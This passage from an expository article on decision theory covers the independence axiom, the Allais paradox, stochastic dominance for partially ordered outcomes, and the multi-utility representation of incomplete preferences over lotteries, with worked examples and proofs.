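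The coin also introduces an order of events, which a lottery lacks because it is only a list of probabilities. *Reconsiderations in the foundations of decision under uncertainty* (1987) suggests that the debate could instead center on transitivity and on the reduction principle, by which preferences depend only on the final probabilities of outcomes. An agent who rejects reduction can accept the whole argument about choosing before and after the toss and still rank one-stage lotteries in a way that violates independence. Fishburn and Wakker note that several theorists have split the axiom into separate principles about choices over time and then dropped the one they found least plausible. So the fact that only one branch can occur is a good reason not to treat the branches like goods in the same basket, but it does not establish the whole axiom.

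### The Allais choices

The best-known challenge to independence comes from the French economist Maurice Allais, who argued with Savage about the axiom at a colloquium in Paris in 1952. Allais offered two choices, each between a safer and a riskier option. The usual version has the following prizes.

| Option | 10% chance | 1% chance | 89% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe 1 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
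| Risky 1 | $5 million | $0 | $1 million |
| Safe 2 | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| Risky 2 | $5 million | $0 | $0 |

Many people choose Safe 1 in the first pair and Risky 2 in the second. But *Decision Theory, Philosophical Perspectives* points out that within each pair, the last column is the same for both options. The other two columns are identical across the pairs. Independence therefore requires an agent to prefer the safe option both times or the risky option both times.

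No utility function fits the common pattern. Write u(0), u(1) and u(5) for the utilities of the three prizes, in millions. A preference for Safe 1 requires

u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0) + 0.89u(1),

and subtracting 0.89u(1) from both sides leaves

0.11u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0).

A preference for Risky 2 requires

0.10u(5) + 0.90u(0) > 0.11u(1) + 0.89u(0),

and subtracting 0.89u(0) from both sides leaves

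0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0) > 0.11u(1).

The two results contradict each other. The algebra holds whatever the size of the utilities, so neither extreme caution nor a rapidly flattening utility for money can explain the pattern.

The conflict also appears in the triangle if W, M and B are $0, $1 million and $5 million. Each risky option lies 0.01 to the right of the safe option it is paired with and 0.10 above it, so the lines joining the two pairs are parallel, with a slope of 10. An agent with u(0) = 0 and u(5) = 1 takes the safe option in both comparisons if u(1) is above 10/11 and the risky option in both if it is below. The common pattern of choices requires indifference curves that are steeper than 10 near M and flatter than 10 near W, which Machina calls "fanning out".

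Savage chose Safe 1 and Risky 2 when he first met the problem, but on reflection he decided that he had made a mistake. In early experiments that Machina reviews, Kenneth MacCrimmon in 1968, and Moskowitz and then Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky in 1974, gave people written arguments for and against the expected utility answer. None of these studies found a predominant net shift towards it. This is evidence against treating the pattern as a slip that people correct once they see it, though it does not prove that the pattern is rational.

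Allais's example is one case of the common consequence effect, which EconPort (2006) describes in general form. People choose between a sure prize x and a gamble P, either of which would be one branch of a larger lottery whose other branch is the same whichever they choose. They tend to take x when the other branch is good and P when it is bad. In Allais's example, x is $1 million, P is a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million, and the other branch pays $1 million in one choice and nothing in the other. Machina's explanation is that people may be less willing to bear further risk when they have just missed a very good result than when they have just escaped a bad one.

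A related effect appears when all the chances of winning shrink by the same factor. Someone might take a sure $3,000 over an 80 per cent chance of $4,000, but a 20 per cent chance of $4,000 over a 25 per cent chance of $3,000. The second pair divides each chance of winning in the first by four, so independence requires the same choice in both. Machina reports that people systematically tend to switch in this way.

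An agent might rank every pair of lotteries and still have no vNM utility function, because it chooses as most people do in Allais's problem. Filling every gap in a partial order therefore does not guarantee linearity in probabilities.

### Fairness and the description of outcomes

Another challenge to independence comes from people who value a lottery for its own sake. A parent has one treat that cannot be divided and two children, Ann and Ben. The parent does not mind which child gets it but would rather toss a coin than hand it to either. This seems reasonable, because the toss gives both children a chance.

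Under independence, a parent cannot prefer tossing a coin for the treat both to giving it to Ann and to giving it to Ben. Compared with giving the treat to Ann, the toss moves half the probability from Ann to Ben. Giving it to Ben moves all of the probability in the same direction, so a parent who prefers the toss to giving it to Ann must also prefer giving it to Ben over giving it to Ann. By the same reasoning, a parent who prefers the toss to giving it to Ben must prefer giving it to Ann over giving it to Ben, which contradicts the first conclusion. Since this argument does not use completeness, the preference is also ruled out for a parent who cannot rank the two children's claims.

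Defenders of the axiom reply that this describes the outcomes too coarsely. "Ann gets the treat after a fair toss" is not the same outcome as "Ann gets the treat because her parent picked her". If the parent cares about the difference, the toss is a lottery over two fair outcomes, each better than either unfair one, and independence is not violated. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher John Broome defends transitivity in a similar way. In his view, if the context of a choice changes how the agent perceives an option, the option's description should include that change. Otherwise, the context makes no difference to the option.

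The same reply can accommodate the Allais choices. Suppose u(0) = 0, u(1) = 0.9 and u(5) = 1, so that Risky 2 is better than Safe 2, and treat "nothing, after turning down a certain million" as a separate outcome with utility d. Safe 1 has an expected utility of 0.9 and Risky 1 has 0.901 + 0.01d, so Safe 1 is better whenever d is below −0.1, which requires only a modest amount of regret.

But if every apparent violation shows only that the outcomes need a finer description, no pattern of choice could violate independence, and the axiom would not constrain anyone. Finer descriptions also create strange lotteries. The theorem covers every lottery over the outcomes, including one that gives "Ann gets the treat after a fair toss" for certain, even though a fair toss could not have made Ann certain to get it.

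The reply is most convincing when the agent cares about the extra feature for reasons unrelated to saving the axiom. The parent passes this test easily, since most people recognise fairness as a reason for tossing a coin. The Allais chooser may pass it too, if fear of regret is their actual reason for taking the million. But if they say they would feel no worse about getting nothing in one case than in the other, redescribing the outcomes does not help, and their preferences violate independence.

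### Versions that come apart without completeness

Independence has several formulations, and the choice between them matters much more without completeness. Under one version, if p ∼ q, then mixing each with the same lottery r in the same proportion preserves the indifference. Fishburn and Wakker note that this is equivalent to versions stated for weak or strict preference, given suitable ordering and continuity conditions. But if an agent is never indifferent between two distinct lotteries, the indifference version holds trivially, however the agent ranks them.

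Sauro (2017), in *On the hierarchical nature of partial preferences over lotteries*, considers software agents that filter offers for a user and refer back any that the user's stated preferences do not settle. He therefore needs a theory that distinguishes indifference from incomparability. He compares the two-way axiom stated at the start of this section with a substitution principle. Under substitution, replacing both lotteries in a mixture with lotteries at least as good gives a mixture at least as good, and the new mixture is strictly better if one of the replacements is strictly better.

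Two-way independence and transitivity together imply substitution, with or without completeness. For the converse, suppose that a mixture containing p is at least as good as the same mixture with q in place of p. Then q cannot be strictly better than p, because substitution would make the second mixture strictly better. If preferences are complete, it follows that p is at least as good as q, but without completeness p and q might be unranked.

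Sauro's counterexample has two outcomes, a and b. The agent prefers lotteries with a higher chance of b, except that it doesn't rank a for certain against any other lottery. So a and b are incomparable. Mixing each of them half and half with a fair toss between a and b gives lotteries with a 25 and a 75 per cent chance of b, and the agent prefers the second. These preferences satisfy substitution, but mixing has turned an unranked pair into a ranked one, which two-way independence forbids. Under the two-way axiom, if p and q are unranked, any two different mixtures of them are also unranked. This follows from the argument from direction, because such mixtures differ by a multiple of p − q.

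Continuity also has several forms. Under a weak form, a lottery that is strictly worse than every proper mixture of p and q cannot be strictly better than p or q. A matching form requires that any lottery ranked strictly between two others be tied with some mixture of them. Under a limit form, if a ranking holds all along two converging sequences of lotteries, it also holds at their limits. Sauro proves that, given completeness and transitivity, either version of independence yields the same theory when combined with any one of these forms. Without completeness, the combinations have different consequences.

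| Independence | Continuity | Effect on unranked pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution | weak | mixing may make them comparable |
| Two-way | weak | distinct mixtures of the two stay unranked |
| Substitution | matching | mixing may make them comparable, and no two lotteries strictly between the same better and worse lottery can be unranked |
| Two-way | matching | distinct mixtures of the two stay unranked, and no two lotteries strictly between the same better and worse lottery can be unranked |
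| Either | limit | distinct mixtures of the two stay unranked |
| Two-way | matching and limit | any two lotteries comparable with a third are comparable with each other |

The combination in the last row implies all the others, and every combination implies the one in the first row. With the limit form, the two versions of independence are equivalent even without completeness. Sauro's counterexample fails the limit form because lotteries with a tiny chance of b are all worse than the fair toss, but the lottery they converge to, a for certain, is not comparable with the fair toss.

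The matching form assumes much more than it appears to. If we add an ideal career and a terrible one to the choice between law and music, the matching form ties law and music each to some mixture of the two, which makes them comparable, just as the solvability axiom did. If a user tells Sauro's software that neither career is preferable, no preferences satisfying the matching form fit the user's statements. Some preferences satisfying the weak form always fit, provided the statements do not contradict one another.

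McCarthy and colleagues report a similar problem with the continuity axiom used earlier for the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. That axiom permits some incomparability, and so does a condition much like Sauro's limit form, applied to mixtures. But if an agent satisfies two-way independence and transitivity, the two conditions together make any two lotteries comparable whenever both are comparable with a third. The person with no view between 30 and 80 per cent can satisfy the limit form by ranking M against the gamble at those two endpoints, or the earlier axiom by leaving them unranked there. They cannot satisfy both, because they rank M and every gamble between B and W above a sure W, so they would have to rank M against all of those gambles.

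## What a ranking of outcomes implies for lotteries

Some continuity axioms force comparisons that an agent never made, and independence and transitivity force some even without continuity. Suppose we know how an agent ranks outcomes, including which pairs they leave unranked. Suppose also that we know only one thing about their attitude to risk, which is that their preferences over lotteries are transitive and satisfy two-way independence. The agent must then rank one lottery at least as high as another whenever the first stochastically dominates the second, and no other rankings of lotteries follow. Roughly, the first lottery dominates the second if we can turn the second into the first by moving probability from worse outcomes to better ones.

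### Moving probability to better outcomes

Let x and y be outcomes with x ≽ y, and let q be a lottery that gives y a probability of at least ε. Moving ε from y to x produces a new lottery p. The two lotteries share everything except the part that moved, so for some lottery r

p = εx + (1−ε)r and q = εy + (1−ε)r.

Since x ≽ y, independence gives p ≽ q. If the agent strictly prefers x to y, independence implies that it also strictly prefers p to q. Transitivity extends the result to any series of such moves. Sauro proves the strict version from every combination of axioms in the earlier table, including the weakest, so it doesn't matter here which version of independence we use.

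In one of Sauro's examples, a user rents computing power at prices that vary with the market. The user prefers 16 GB of memory to 8 GB at the same price, and prefers to pay less for the same machine. But the user doesn't rank a 16 GB machine at $0.40 an hour against an 8 GB machine at $0.20. The 8 GB offer costs $0.20, $0.40 or $0.60 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The 16 GB offer costs $0.20 or $0.40 with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3. This table shows how much probability to move from each 8 GB result to each 16 GB result.

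| From | To 16 GB at $0.20 | To 16 GB at $0.40 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 GB at $0.20 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 8 GB at $0.40 | 1/12 | 5/12 | 1/2 |
| 8 GB at $0.60 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Total | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |

The only possible move between unranked results is from 8 GB at $0.20 to 16 GB at $0.40, and the table shows no probability moving between them. Every other move is an improvement, so the user must prefer the 16 GB offer.

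Dominance can also be justified without independence. Russell's *Fixing Stochastic Dominance* derives it from two weaker principles. The first is that an option certain to turn out at least as well as another is at least as good. The second is that two options are equally good if each outcome has the same probability under one as under the other. Suppose one gamble wins a scooter if a red card is drawn, and another wins it only if a diamond is drawn. The red-card gamble never turns out worse, so it is at least as good. A third gamble, which wins on a club, sometimes beats the red-card gamble, but it has the same probabilities as the diamond gamble and so is no better than the red-card gamble. The same argument works whenever one lottery dominates another, because a table like the one above can match their results so that the dominant lottery never turns out worse. An agent can therefore reject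 independence and still accept dominance. Philosophers dispute whether agents with gaps in their preferences must accept dominance, and *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* argues that they must.

### Three tests for dominance

Finding a suitable set of moves is one way to show that p dominates q. Two other tests give the same answer.

- Transfer test: we can turn q into p by moving probability only from outcomes to others at least as good.
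- Threshold test: p gives at least as much probability as q to every upward-closed set. (A set is upward-closed if it contains everything at least as good as any of its members.)
- Utility test: p has at least as high an expected utility as q under every utility function that respects the ranking, meaning that u(x) ≥ u(y) whenever x ≽ y.

The utility test uses functions like the one-way representations described earlier. Each of these functions is arbitrary, but a comparison that comes out the same way under all of them doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice among them.

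With finitely many outcomes, a lottery that passes one test passes all three.

1. From transfers to utilities. Moving ε from y to x changes the expected utility by ε[u(x) − u(y)]. This is never negative if u respects the ranking and x ≽ y.
2. From utilities to thresholds. Take any upward-closed set U, and let u be 1 for outcomes in U and 0 for all others. This function respects the ranking, and its expected value is the probability of U. So if p passes the utility test, it gives U at least as much probability as q does.
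3. From thresholds to transfers. Suppose no set of permitted moves turns q into p. A standard theorem about flows through networks then guarantees a bottleneck: some group S of outcomes has more probability under q than p gives to all the outcomes at least as good as some member of S. Call this larger collection U. It is upward-closed and contains S, so q gives U more probability than p does, and p fails the threshold test.

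Most of the difficulty lies in step 3. *A monotone isomorphism theorem* (2015) notes that the proof is non-trivial even for finite sets, although it is easy when the outcomes are fully ranked, because the two lotteries can then be lined up from worst to best. Mathematicians usually call the result Strassen's theorem, after a 1965 paper by Volker Strassen. *Some remarks on associated random fields, random measures and point processes* (2019) calls the name "formally misleading", because Strassen only briefly mentioned the result as a possible application of another theorem. According to *Almost stochastic dominance via optimal transport* (2026), the result is part of a theorem that Kamae and colleagues published in 1977.

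The transfer test is often the easiest to run on a computer. Twenty outcomes with no ranked pairs have more than a million upward-closed sets, but Sauro's procedure avoids listing them. It lets probability flow only from worse outcomes to better ones, and calculates whether enough can flow to turn one lottery into the other.

### Why nothing else follows

Independence implies no comparisons beyond those dominance makes, because dominance is a ranking of lotteries that satisfies independence. Mixing p and q with the same lottery r, in proportion α, multiplies the difference between their probabilities of any upward-closed set by α. The sign of the difference stays the same, so the mixtures pass the threshold test exactly when p and q do. Dominance is also reflexive and transitive, and it ranks sure outcomes as the agent does. An agent could therefore have exactly the preferences that dominance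 requires without violating any of the assumptions.

This makes dominance the smallest ranking of lotteries that extends the ranking of outcomes and satisfies independence, and every other such ranking contains it. Quah and Tang (2026), in *Revealed Convex Preference*, test whether a person's choices fit a certain kind of complete preference. Because dominance satisfies independence, they can require the preference to respect dominance without checking its infinitely many comparisons one by one. Lederman uses the same ranking to show that independence can coexist with Negative Dominance, the principle that an agent prefers one lottery to another only if they prefer some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second.

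Requiring the limit form of continuity adds nothing, since an inequality between probabilities that holds at every step of two converging sequences also holds at their limits. Even the full set of von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms adds no comparison that all agents with the same ranking of outcomes must share. If p does not dominate q, some utility function that respects the ranking gives q the higher expected utility. This function may assign equal utility to two outcomes that the agent ranks strictly, but a small enough adjustment can separate them while keeping q's expected utility higher. An agent with the adjusted utilities satisfies all four axioms and prefers q to p.

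### Where the textbook test fails

Textbooks usually define dominance with a simpler test. For every outcome o, p must give at least as high a probability as q to the set of outcomes at least as good as o. When a finite set of outcomes is fully ranked, this is equivalent to the threshold test, because every upward-closed set has a worst member and consists of everything at least as good as that member. In a partial order, an upward-closed set can have two lowest members with neither above the other, and the textbook test does not cover such a set.

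Lederman gives an example of the resulting error, which he credits to Russell. Each outcome is a pair of numbers, say of apples and oranges. The agent prefers more of either fruit but does not rank outcomes that trade one for the other. Lottery f gives (2,2) with probability 2/3 + ε, where ε is small and positive, and (0,0) otherwise. Lottery g gives equal chances of (2,0), (0,2) and (2,2).

| Set of outcomes | Probability under f | Probability under g |
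|---|---|---|
| at least as good as (2,2) | 2/3 + ε | 1/3 |
| at least as good as (2,0) | 2/3 + ε | 2/3 |
| at least as good as (0,2) | 2/3 + ε | 2/3 |
| at least as good as (0,0) | 1 | 1 |
| at least as good as (2,0) or (0,2) | 2/3 + ε | 1 |

The textbook test checks only sets like those in the first four rows, and f passes. But f has almost a one-in-three chance of (0,0), which is worse than anything g can give, so turning g into f would require moving some probability down to (0,0). The last row, which the test leaves out, shows the same problem.

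Assigning utilities to the outcomes confirms that neither lottery dominates the other. Suppose (0,0) has utility 0, (2,2) has utility 10, and ε is 0.01, so that f has an expected utility of about 6.8. If (2,0) and (0,2) have utility 9 each, g is better than f, with an expected utility of about 9.3, but if they have utility 1 each, g is worse, with an expected utility of 4. Both assignments respect the ranking, so an agent with no other preferences leaves f and g unranked.

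In Russell's own version, a writer wants good coffee and a quiet room and does not rank one above the other. One café offers both whenever it is open, but it is closed a third of the time, and finding it closed costs her most of a day's work. The other is always open and is equally likely to offer both, only the coffee, or only the quiet. She can sensibly choose the second café, yet the textbook principle implies that the first is at least as good. Lederman's ε strengthens the example by making f strictly more likely than g to reach each of the first three thresholds, and the test still gives the wrong answer. Russell lists six works that state the principle in its textbook form, and at least one applies it to incommensurable outcomes.

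The threshold test can also fail when a lottery has infinitely many possible outcomes. Russell imagines someone for whom any increase in love, however small, outweighs any amount of money. The amount of love in her life is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, whether or not she picks up a $100 bill. The probability of more than a given amount of love is therefore the same in both cases, and exact ties in love have probability zero. So every upward-closed set has the same probability either way, and the threshold test treats leaving the money as no worse than taking it, although no matching of results supports this. *Almost stochastic dominance via optimal transport* avoids such cases by assuming that the ranking of outcomes is preserved in limits. That assumption fails here because a little more love without the $100 is better than a little less with it, but this is no longer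 true when the difference in love is zero. Lotteries with finitely many possible outcomes never raise this problem, even if the outcomes are only partially ordered.

### When the outcomes are fully ranked

If B ranks above M and M above W, the upward-closed sets that matter are {B} and {M, B}. So p dominates q exactly when p has at least as high a chance of B as q and no higher a chance of W than q. In the lottery triangle, the lotteries that dominate q lie above it, to its left, or both.

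Mixtures of M and B lie directly above a sure M and are better, while mixtures of M and W lie directly to its right and are worse. Every other lottery, including any gamble between B and W, has some chance of both B and W, and dominance does not rank it against M. Even a gamble with a 99.9 per cent chance of B and W otherwise is not ranked above M, since an agent with u(M) = 0.9995 would prefer M. Dominance also does not rank M above a gamble with a 0.1 per cent chance of B and W otherwise, since an agent with u(M) = 0.0005 would prefer the gamble.

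The person with no view between 30 and 80 per cent has therefore told us more than their ranking of the three outcomes. Their gap covers slopes between 3/7 and 4, while under dominance alone it would cover every upward slope. The usual continuity axiom rules out the wider gap because it requires some gamble between B and W to be better than M, but it doesn't specify how high the chance of B must be.

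Dominance also does not rule out the common pattern of Allais choices. In each pair, the riskier option has a higher chance of paying $5 million and a higher chance of paying nothing than the safer one, so dominance does not rank the two.

Still, a full ranking of outcomes settles many comparisons. If we pick two lotteries p and q over W, M and B at random, with every point in the triangle equally likely, one dominates the other two times in three. With n fully ranked outcomes, the chance is 2/n, so with ten outcomes it is only one in five. Suppose we go through the outcomes from best to worst and keep a running total of p's probabilities minus q's. If the total never falls below zero, p dominates q. The total always ends at zero, so if we arrange the n differences in a circle, it stays at or above zero from only one starting point, the one just after its lowest value. All starting points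 are equally likely, so p dominates q with probability 1/n, and q dominates p with the same probability.

### When some outcomes are unranked

Dominance ranks far fewer pairs of lotteries in the career example. Nothing except C is at least as good as C, so {C} is an upward-closed set, and p can dominate q only if p has at least as high a chance of C. The two legal careers also form an upward-closed set, so p must have at least as high a chance of a legal career, and hence no higher a chance of C. Therefore p can dominate q only if both have the same chance of C. When they do, p dominates q if it has at least as high a chance of A+.

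A fair toss between A+ and C is thus better than a fair toss between A and C. But dominance does not rank a 50 per cent chance of C (with A+ otherwise) against a 49 per cent chance of C (with A otherwise). The first lottery replaces almost all of the chance of the lower-paid legal career with a chance of the higher-paid one, but it also makes C slightly more likely, and nothing in the person's preferences limits how bad C could be. If we pick two lotteries over A, A+ and C at random, the probability that dominance ranks them is zero.

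Sauro uses this ranking, with other labels, as an example that satisfies two-way independence and both the matching and limit forms of continuity, the most demanding combination in his hierarchy. That combination requires any two lotteries comparable with a third to be comparable with each other. The careers meet this condition because all the lotteries with the same chance of C are ranked among themselves and against nothing else. So strong axioms can leave nearly every pair of lotteries unranked if the ranking of outcomes contains too few comparisons.

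### What a utility function adds

A vNM utility function must settle every comparison that dominance leaves open. It has to rank C against the legal careers, A and A+, and fix how much added probability of one outcome makes up for a lower probability of another. With u(A) = 0 and u(A+) = 1, only u(C) remains to be chosen. C ranks last if u(C) is below 0, between A and A+ if it is between 0 and 1, and first if it is above 1. It ties with A at 0 and with A+ at 1.

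Suppose the person decides that C is the best of the three, which is one of several ways to extend the partial order to a total one. Dominance then ranks two-thirds of randomly chosen pairs of lotteries, up from zero. In the remaining third, one lottery has a higher chance of both C and A, and the other has a higher chance of A+. The order of the careers doesn't determine which of these lotteries is better, since u(C) could be any number above 1.

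| Preferences over careers | Share of random pairs ranked |
|---|---|
| A+ above A, C unranked | 0 |
| C above A+ above A | 2/3 |
| C above A+ above A, with u(C) fixed | 1 |

The value of u(C) sets the rate at which added chances of C compensate for added chances of A. Suppose the chance of A rises by one percentage point at the expense of A+. To compensate, the person needs some additional chance of C, also at the expense of A+. The increase needed is half a percentage point if u(C) is 3 and ten percentage points if u(C) is 1.1. This rate is the slope of the person's indifference curves, so it is the same for every lottery over the three careers. With n outcomes, not all tied, the best and worst fix the scale, and a utility must be specified for each of the other n − 2.

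An agent can also have only some of these preferences. The person with no view between 30 and 80 per cent rejects any value of u(M) below 0.3 or above 0.8 but does not choose among the values in between. To represent this person, we need more than one utility function, but not all the functions that respect the ranking of outcomes.

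## Incomplete preferences that satisfy independence

An agent that leaves some lotteries unranked has no single vNM utility function. If its preferences satisfy the other axioms, however, a set of such functions can represent them. The agent then regards lottery p as at least as good as lottery q exactly when p has at least as high an expected utility under every function in the set. Economists call this a multi-utility representation. It reduces to ordinary expected utility when one function is enough, and to stochastic dominance when the set contains every function that respects the ranking of outcomes.

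### The multi-utility theorem

Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2014), in *Harsanyi’s aggregation theorem with incomplete preferences*, state the theorem for finitely many outcomes. Preferences over lotteries are reflexive and transitive and satisfy two-way independence and the limit form of continuity if and only if there is a set U of utility functions such that, for all lotteries p and q,

p ≽ q exactly when Σ p(x)u(x) ≥ Σ q(x)u(x) for every u in U.

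These axioms replace von Neumann and Morgenstern's completeness axiom with reflexivity and slightly strengthen their continuity axiom. If the preferences are also complete, a single function can replace U, which gives the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem.

The set U distinguishes indifference from incomparability, which a single utility function cannot do. The agent is indifferent between lotteries p and q if they have equal expected utilities under every function in U. It strictly prefers p if p's expected utility is at least as high as q's under every function and higher under at least one. If p has a higher expected utility than q under one function and a lower one under another, the two are incomparable.

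Aumann's 1962 theory supplied only half of this result, as explained below. Danan and colleagues credit the full result to *Multiperson Utility* (1998), by Lloyd Shapley and Manel Baucells, and to a 2004 paper by Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok. Shapley and Baucells were studying how a group's preferences relate to its members' preferences, and a group whose members disagree is an obvious source of incomplete preferences.

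### A range of utilities for one outcome

Suppose the person with no view between 30 and 80 per cent reflects and narrows that range to between 30 and 60 per cent. With u(W) = 0 and u(B) = 1, the functions that represent this person are now those with u(M) from 0.3 to 0.6.

The earlier lottery, which gives W, M and B with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, has expected utility 0.3 + 0.5u(M), which ranges from 0.45 to 0.6. A fair toss between W and B has expected utility 0.5 whatever u(M) is. The lottery therefore has higher expected utility than the toss if u(M) is above 0.4 and lower if it is below 0.4, so the person does not rank the two.

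They do rank the lottery against many other gambles. It is better than any gamble with a chance of B of 45 per cent or less, and worse than any with a chance of 60 per cent or more. The substitution step in the von Neumann–Morgenstern proof gives the same bounds. Replacing M with a 30 per cent gamble, which is worse than M, turns the lottery into a 45 per cent gamble. Replacing M with a 60 per cent gamble, which is better than M, turns it into a 60 per cent gamble. So without completeness, the proof still gives an upper and a lower bound for each lottery, though not a single number.

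A person may rank two lotteries even if their ranges overlap. For example, a lottery that gives M with probability 0.9 and W otherwise scores between 0.27 and 0.54, which overlaps with the range for M. The person still prefers M, because M scores higher whichever value of u(M) we pick. We therefore have to compare lotteries using the same function for both. If the ranges do not overlap, the person does rank the two lotteries.

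In the lottery triangle, the lower threshold narrows the person's gap to slopes between 3/7 and 3/2. The lines through a lottery q with these two slopes cross only at q, so the person is not indifferent between q and any other lottery over W, M and B. The same is true whenever the person has a range of values for u(M), even a narrow one.

### The careers as pairs of numbers

Two utility functions are enough to represent the choice between law and music. Let the utility pairs be (1, 0) for A, (1.1, 0.1) for A+ and (0, 1) for C. The pair for a lottery is the probability-weighted average of the pairs for its outcomes.

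| Option | First utility | Second utility |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| A+ | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| C | 0 | 1 |
| 50% C, otherwise A+ | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 49% C, otherwise A | 0.51 | 0.49 |

A+ has higher numbers than A in both columns, so the person prefers A+. C has a lower first number and a higher second number than either legal career, so the person does not rank it against them. No single utility function could represent this pattern.

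Dominance alone did not rank the lotteries in the last two rows, but here the first is better because it scores higher in both columns. These two functions also limit how good or bad C can be, which dominance did not. If we rescale each function so that A is 0 and A+ is 1, C becomes −10 under the first and 10 under the second. So moving from law to music is worth somewhere between −10 and 10 times as much as the raise from A to A+.

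These bounds also determine how much better the legal career would have to be for the person to prefer it to music. A legal career better than A by ten of these units would be (2, 1), which is at least as high as C in both columns and higher in the first, so the person would choose it over music. For lotteries, moving ten percentage points of probability from A to A+ makes up for moving one point between A and C, in either direction.

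The theorem guarantees that suitable functions exist, but the same preferences have many such representations, and the functions in any of them need not match reasons the person would give. The theorem therefore does not justify reading the first column as money and the second as artistic satisfaction.

### Why the theorem holds

One direction is quick to prove, because the ranking given by a single utility function has all four properties, and so does the ranking that keeps only the comparisons on which several functions agree.

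For the converse, we start from the difference p − q, which lists the change in each outcome's probability from q to p. We showed earlier that, under independence, the ranking of p and q depends only on the direction of p − q.

1. Collect the preferred directions. Let K contain every list λ(p − q) for which p ≽ q and λ ≥ 0. By the argument from direction, p ≽ q exactly when p − q is in K. Multiplying a member of K by a positive number gives another member, which makes K a cone.

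2. Show that K is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members. Suppose p ≽ q and s ≽ t. Independence gives αp + (1−α)s ≽ αq + (1−α)s, and also αq + (1−α)s ≽ αq + (1−α)t. By transitivity, the first of these lotteries is at least as good as the last. The difference between them is α(p − q) + (1−α)(s − t), so this average is in K.

3. Show that K is closed, meaning that it contains its own limits. Let c be the lottery that makes all outcomes equally likely, and suppose that members k₁, k₂, … of K approach some k. For a small enough ε, adding ε times any of them to c gives another lottery, which is at least as good as c by step 1. By the limit form of continuity, c + εk ≽ c. So k is in K.

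4. Find a utility function for each missing preference. Let d be a difference outside K. Because K is closed, it has a point k* nearest to d. Set u = k* − d, which is a list of one number per outcome and therefore a utility function.
   - For every k in K, Σ k(x)u(x) ≥ 0. Otherwise, adding a little of k to k* would give a point of K closer to d.
   - Also, Σ k*(x)u(x) = 0, since otherwise stretching or shrinking k* slightly would bring it closer to d.
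   - Since d = k* − u, it follows that Σ d(x)u(x) = −Σ u(x)², which is negative.

5. Put the functions together. Let U contain every u for which Σ k(x)u(x) ≥ 0 for all k in K. If p ≽ q, then p − q is in K, so p scores at least as high as q under every function in U. If not, then p − q is outside K, and step 4 supplies a function in U under which p scores lower than q.

The differences that a utility function scores at zero or above form a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary through zero. The proof shows that K is the intersection of such half-spaces. With three outcomes, the differences form a plane, so for the person with u(M) between 0.3 and 0.6, K is the wedge where two half-planes overlap. Completeness would require K to contain every difference or its opposite. Unless everything is tied, the only closed convex cone with that property is a single half-space.

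U is the dual cone of K. *Coordinate-free utility theory* (Aryal, 2025) similarly obtains the admissible utilities as a dual cone, starting from an ordered group that records an agent's trade-offs.

### From stated preferences to utilities

The same geometry works for an agent that has stated only a few preferences. Nau (2006), in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, calls a list of preferences a basis if all the others follow from it by the axioms. Each preference in the basis adds one direction to the cone and gives an inequality that every utility function in U must satisfy.

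Once we know that B is best and W is worst, two statements are enough to describe the preferences of the person with three outcomes. M is at least as good as the 30 per cent gamble, so u(M) ≥ 0.3, and the 60 per cent gamble is at least as good as M, so u(M) ≤ 0.6. If they later decide that a lottery with a 0.3 chance of B, 0.5 of M and 0.2 of W is at least as good as the fair toss, we add 0.3 + 0.5u(M) ≥ 0.5, which raises the lower limit to 0.4. They must then also prefer M to every gamble with a chance of B between 30 and 40 per cent. A single new preference narrows the range of u(M) for every comparison that involves M, but it need not reduce that range to one value, as a single utility function would.

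To check whether another preference p ≽ q follows from the list, we find the smallest value of Σ [p(x) − q(x)]u(x) that the inequalities allow. If it is zero or more, the preference follows. When the basis is finite, this is a linear program, which computers solve easily even with many outcomes.

### How far the set is unique

A vNM utility function is unique except for its zero and unit. With a set of functions, we can change the zero and unit of each function separately. In the careers example, multiplying the second column by 100 changes none of the preferences. We therefore can't compare C's advantage in the second column with A's advantage in the first.

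We can also add or remove some functions without changing the preferences. If p scores at least as high as q under two functions, it also does under any weighted average of them. The values 0.3 and 0.6 for u(M) therefore represent the same preferences as the whole range between them. Adding limits doesn't change the weak preferences either, so the range without its endpoints would give the same ones.

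According to Danan and colleagues, two sets of utility functions represent the same preferences exactly when they generate the same closed convex cone. The cone is formed by taking all positive multiples and sums of a set's members, adding constants, and including all limits. The preferences therefore determine a unique cone, though different sets can generate it. For complete preferences with at least one strict preference, the cone consists of the nonnegative multiples of one function plus constants, which is the usual uniqueness result for vNM utility.

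If all the utility functions rank the same outcome W lowest and the same outcome B highest, we can set u(W) = 0 and u(B) = 1 for each of them. Exactly one closed and convex set of utility functions then represents the agent's preferences. For the person with three outcomes, this set contains every function that gives the middle outcome a utility from 0.3 to 0.6.

The person's preferences can be represented by two utility functions or by infinitely many, so the number of functions in a representation has little meaning by itself. With four or more outcomes, the cone of preferred directions can be round, and then no finite set of functions can represent the preferences.

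### Aumann's one-way utility

Aumann proved a weaker result. Under his axioms there is a single function u such that p has a higher expected utility than q whenever the agent strictly prefers p, and the same expected utility whenever the agent is indifferent. A higher expected utility does not imply a preference, since p may also have a higher expected utility when the agent does not rank the two. Such a function is the counterpart for lotteries of a "weak" utility function for outcomes, but it must also be linear in probabilities.

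With finitely many outcomes, averaging the functions in a multi-utility representation gives such a function. For the person whose u(M) lies between 0.3 and 0.6, a value of 0.45 agrees with every strict preference. A value of 0.6 fails because it ties M with the 60 per cent gamble, which the person strictly prefers because it scores higher than M under every other function in the set.

An agent can use a one-way utility u to find acceptable choices. If it picks the available lottery with the highest expected utility under u, no other available lottery is strictly better, because a strictly better lottery would have a higher expected utility.

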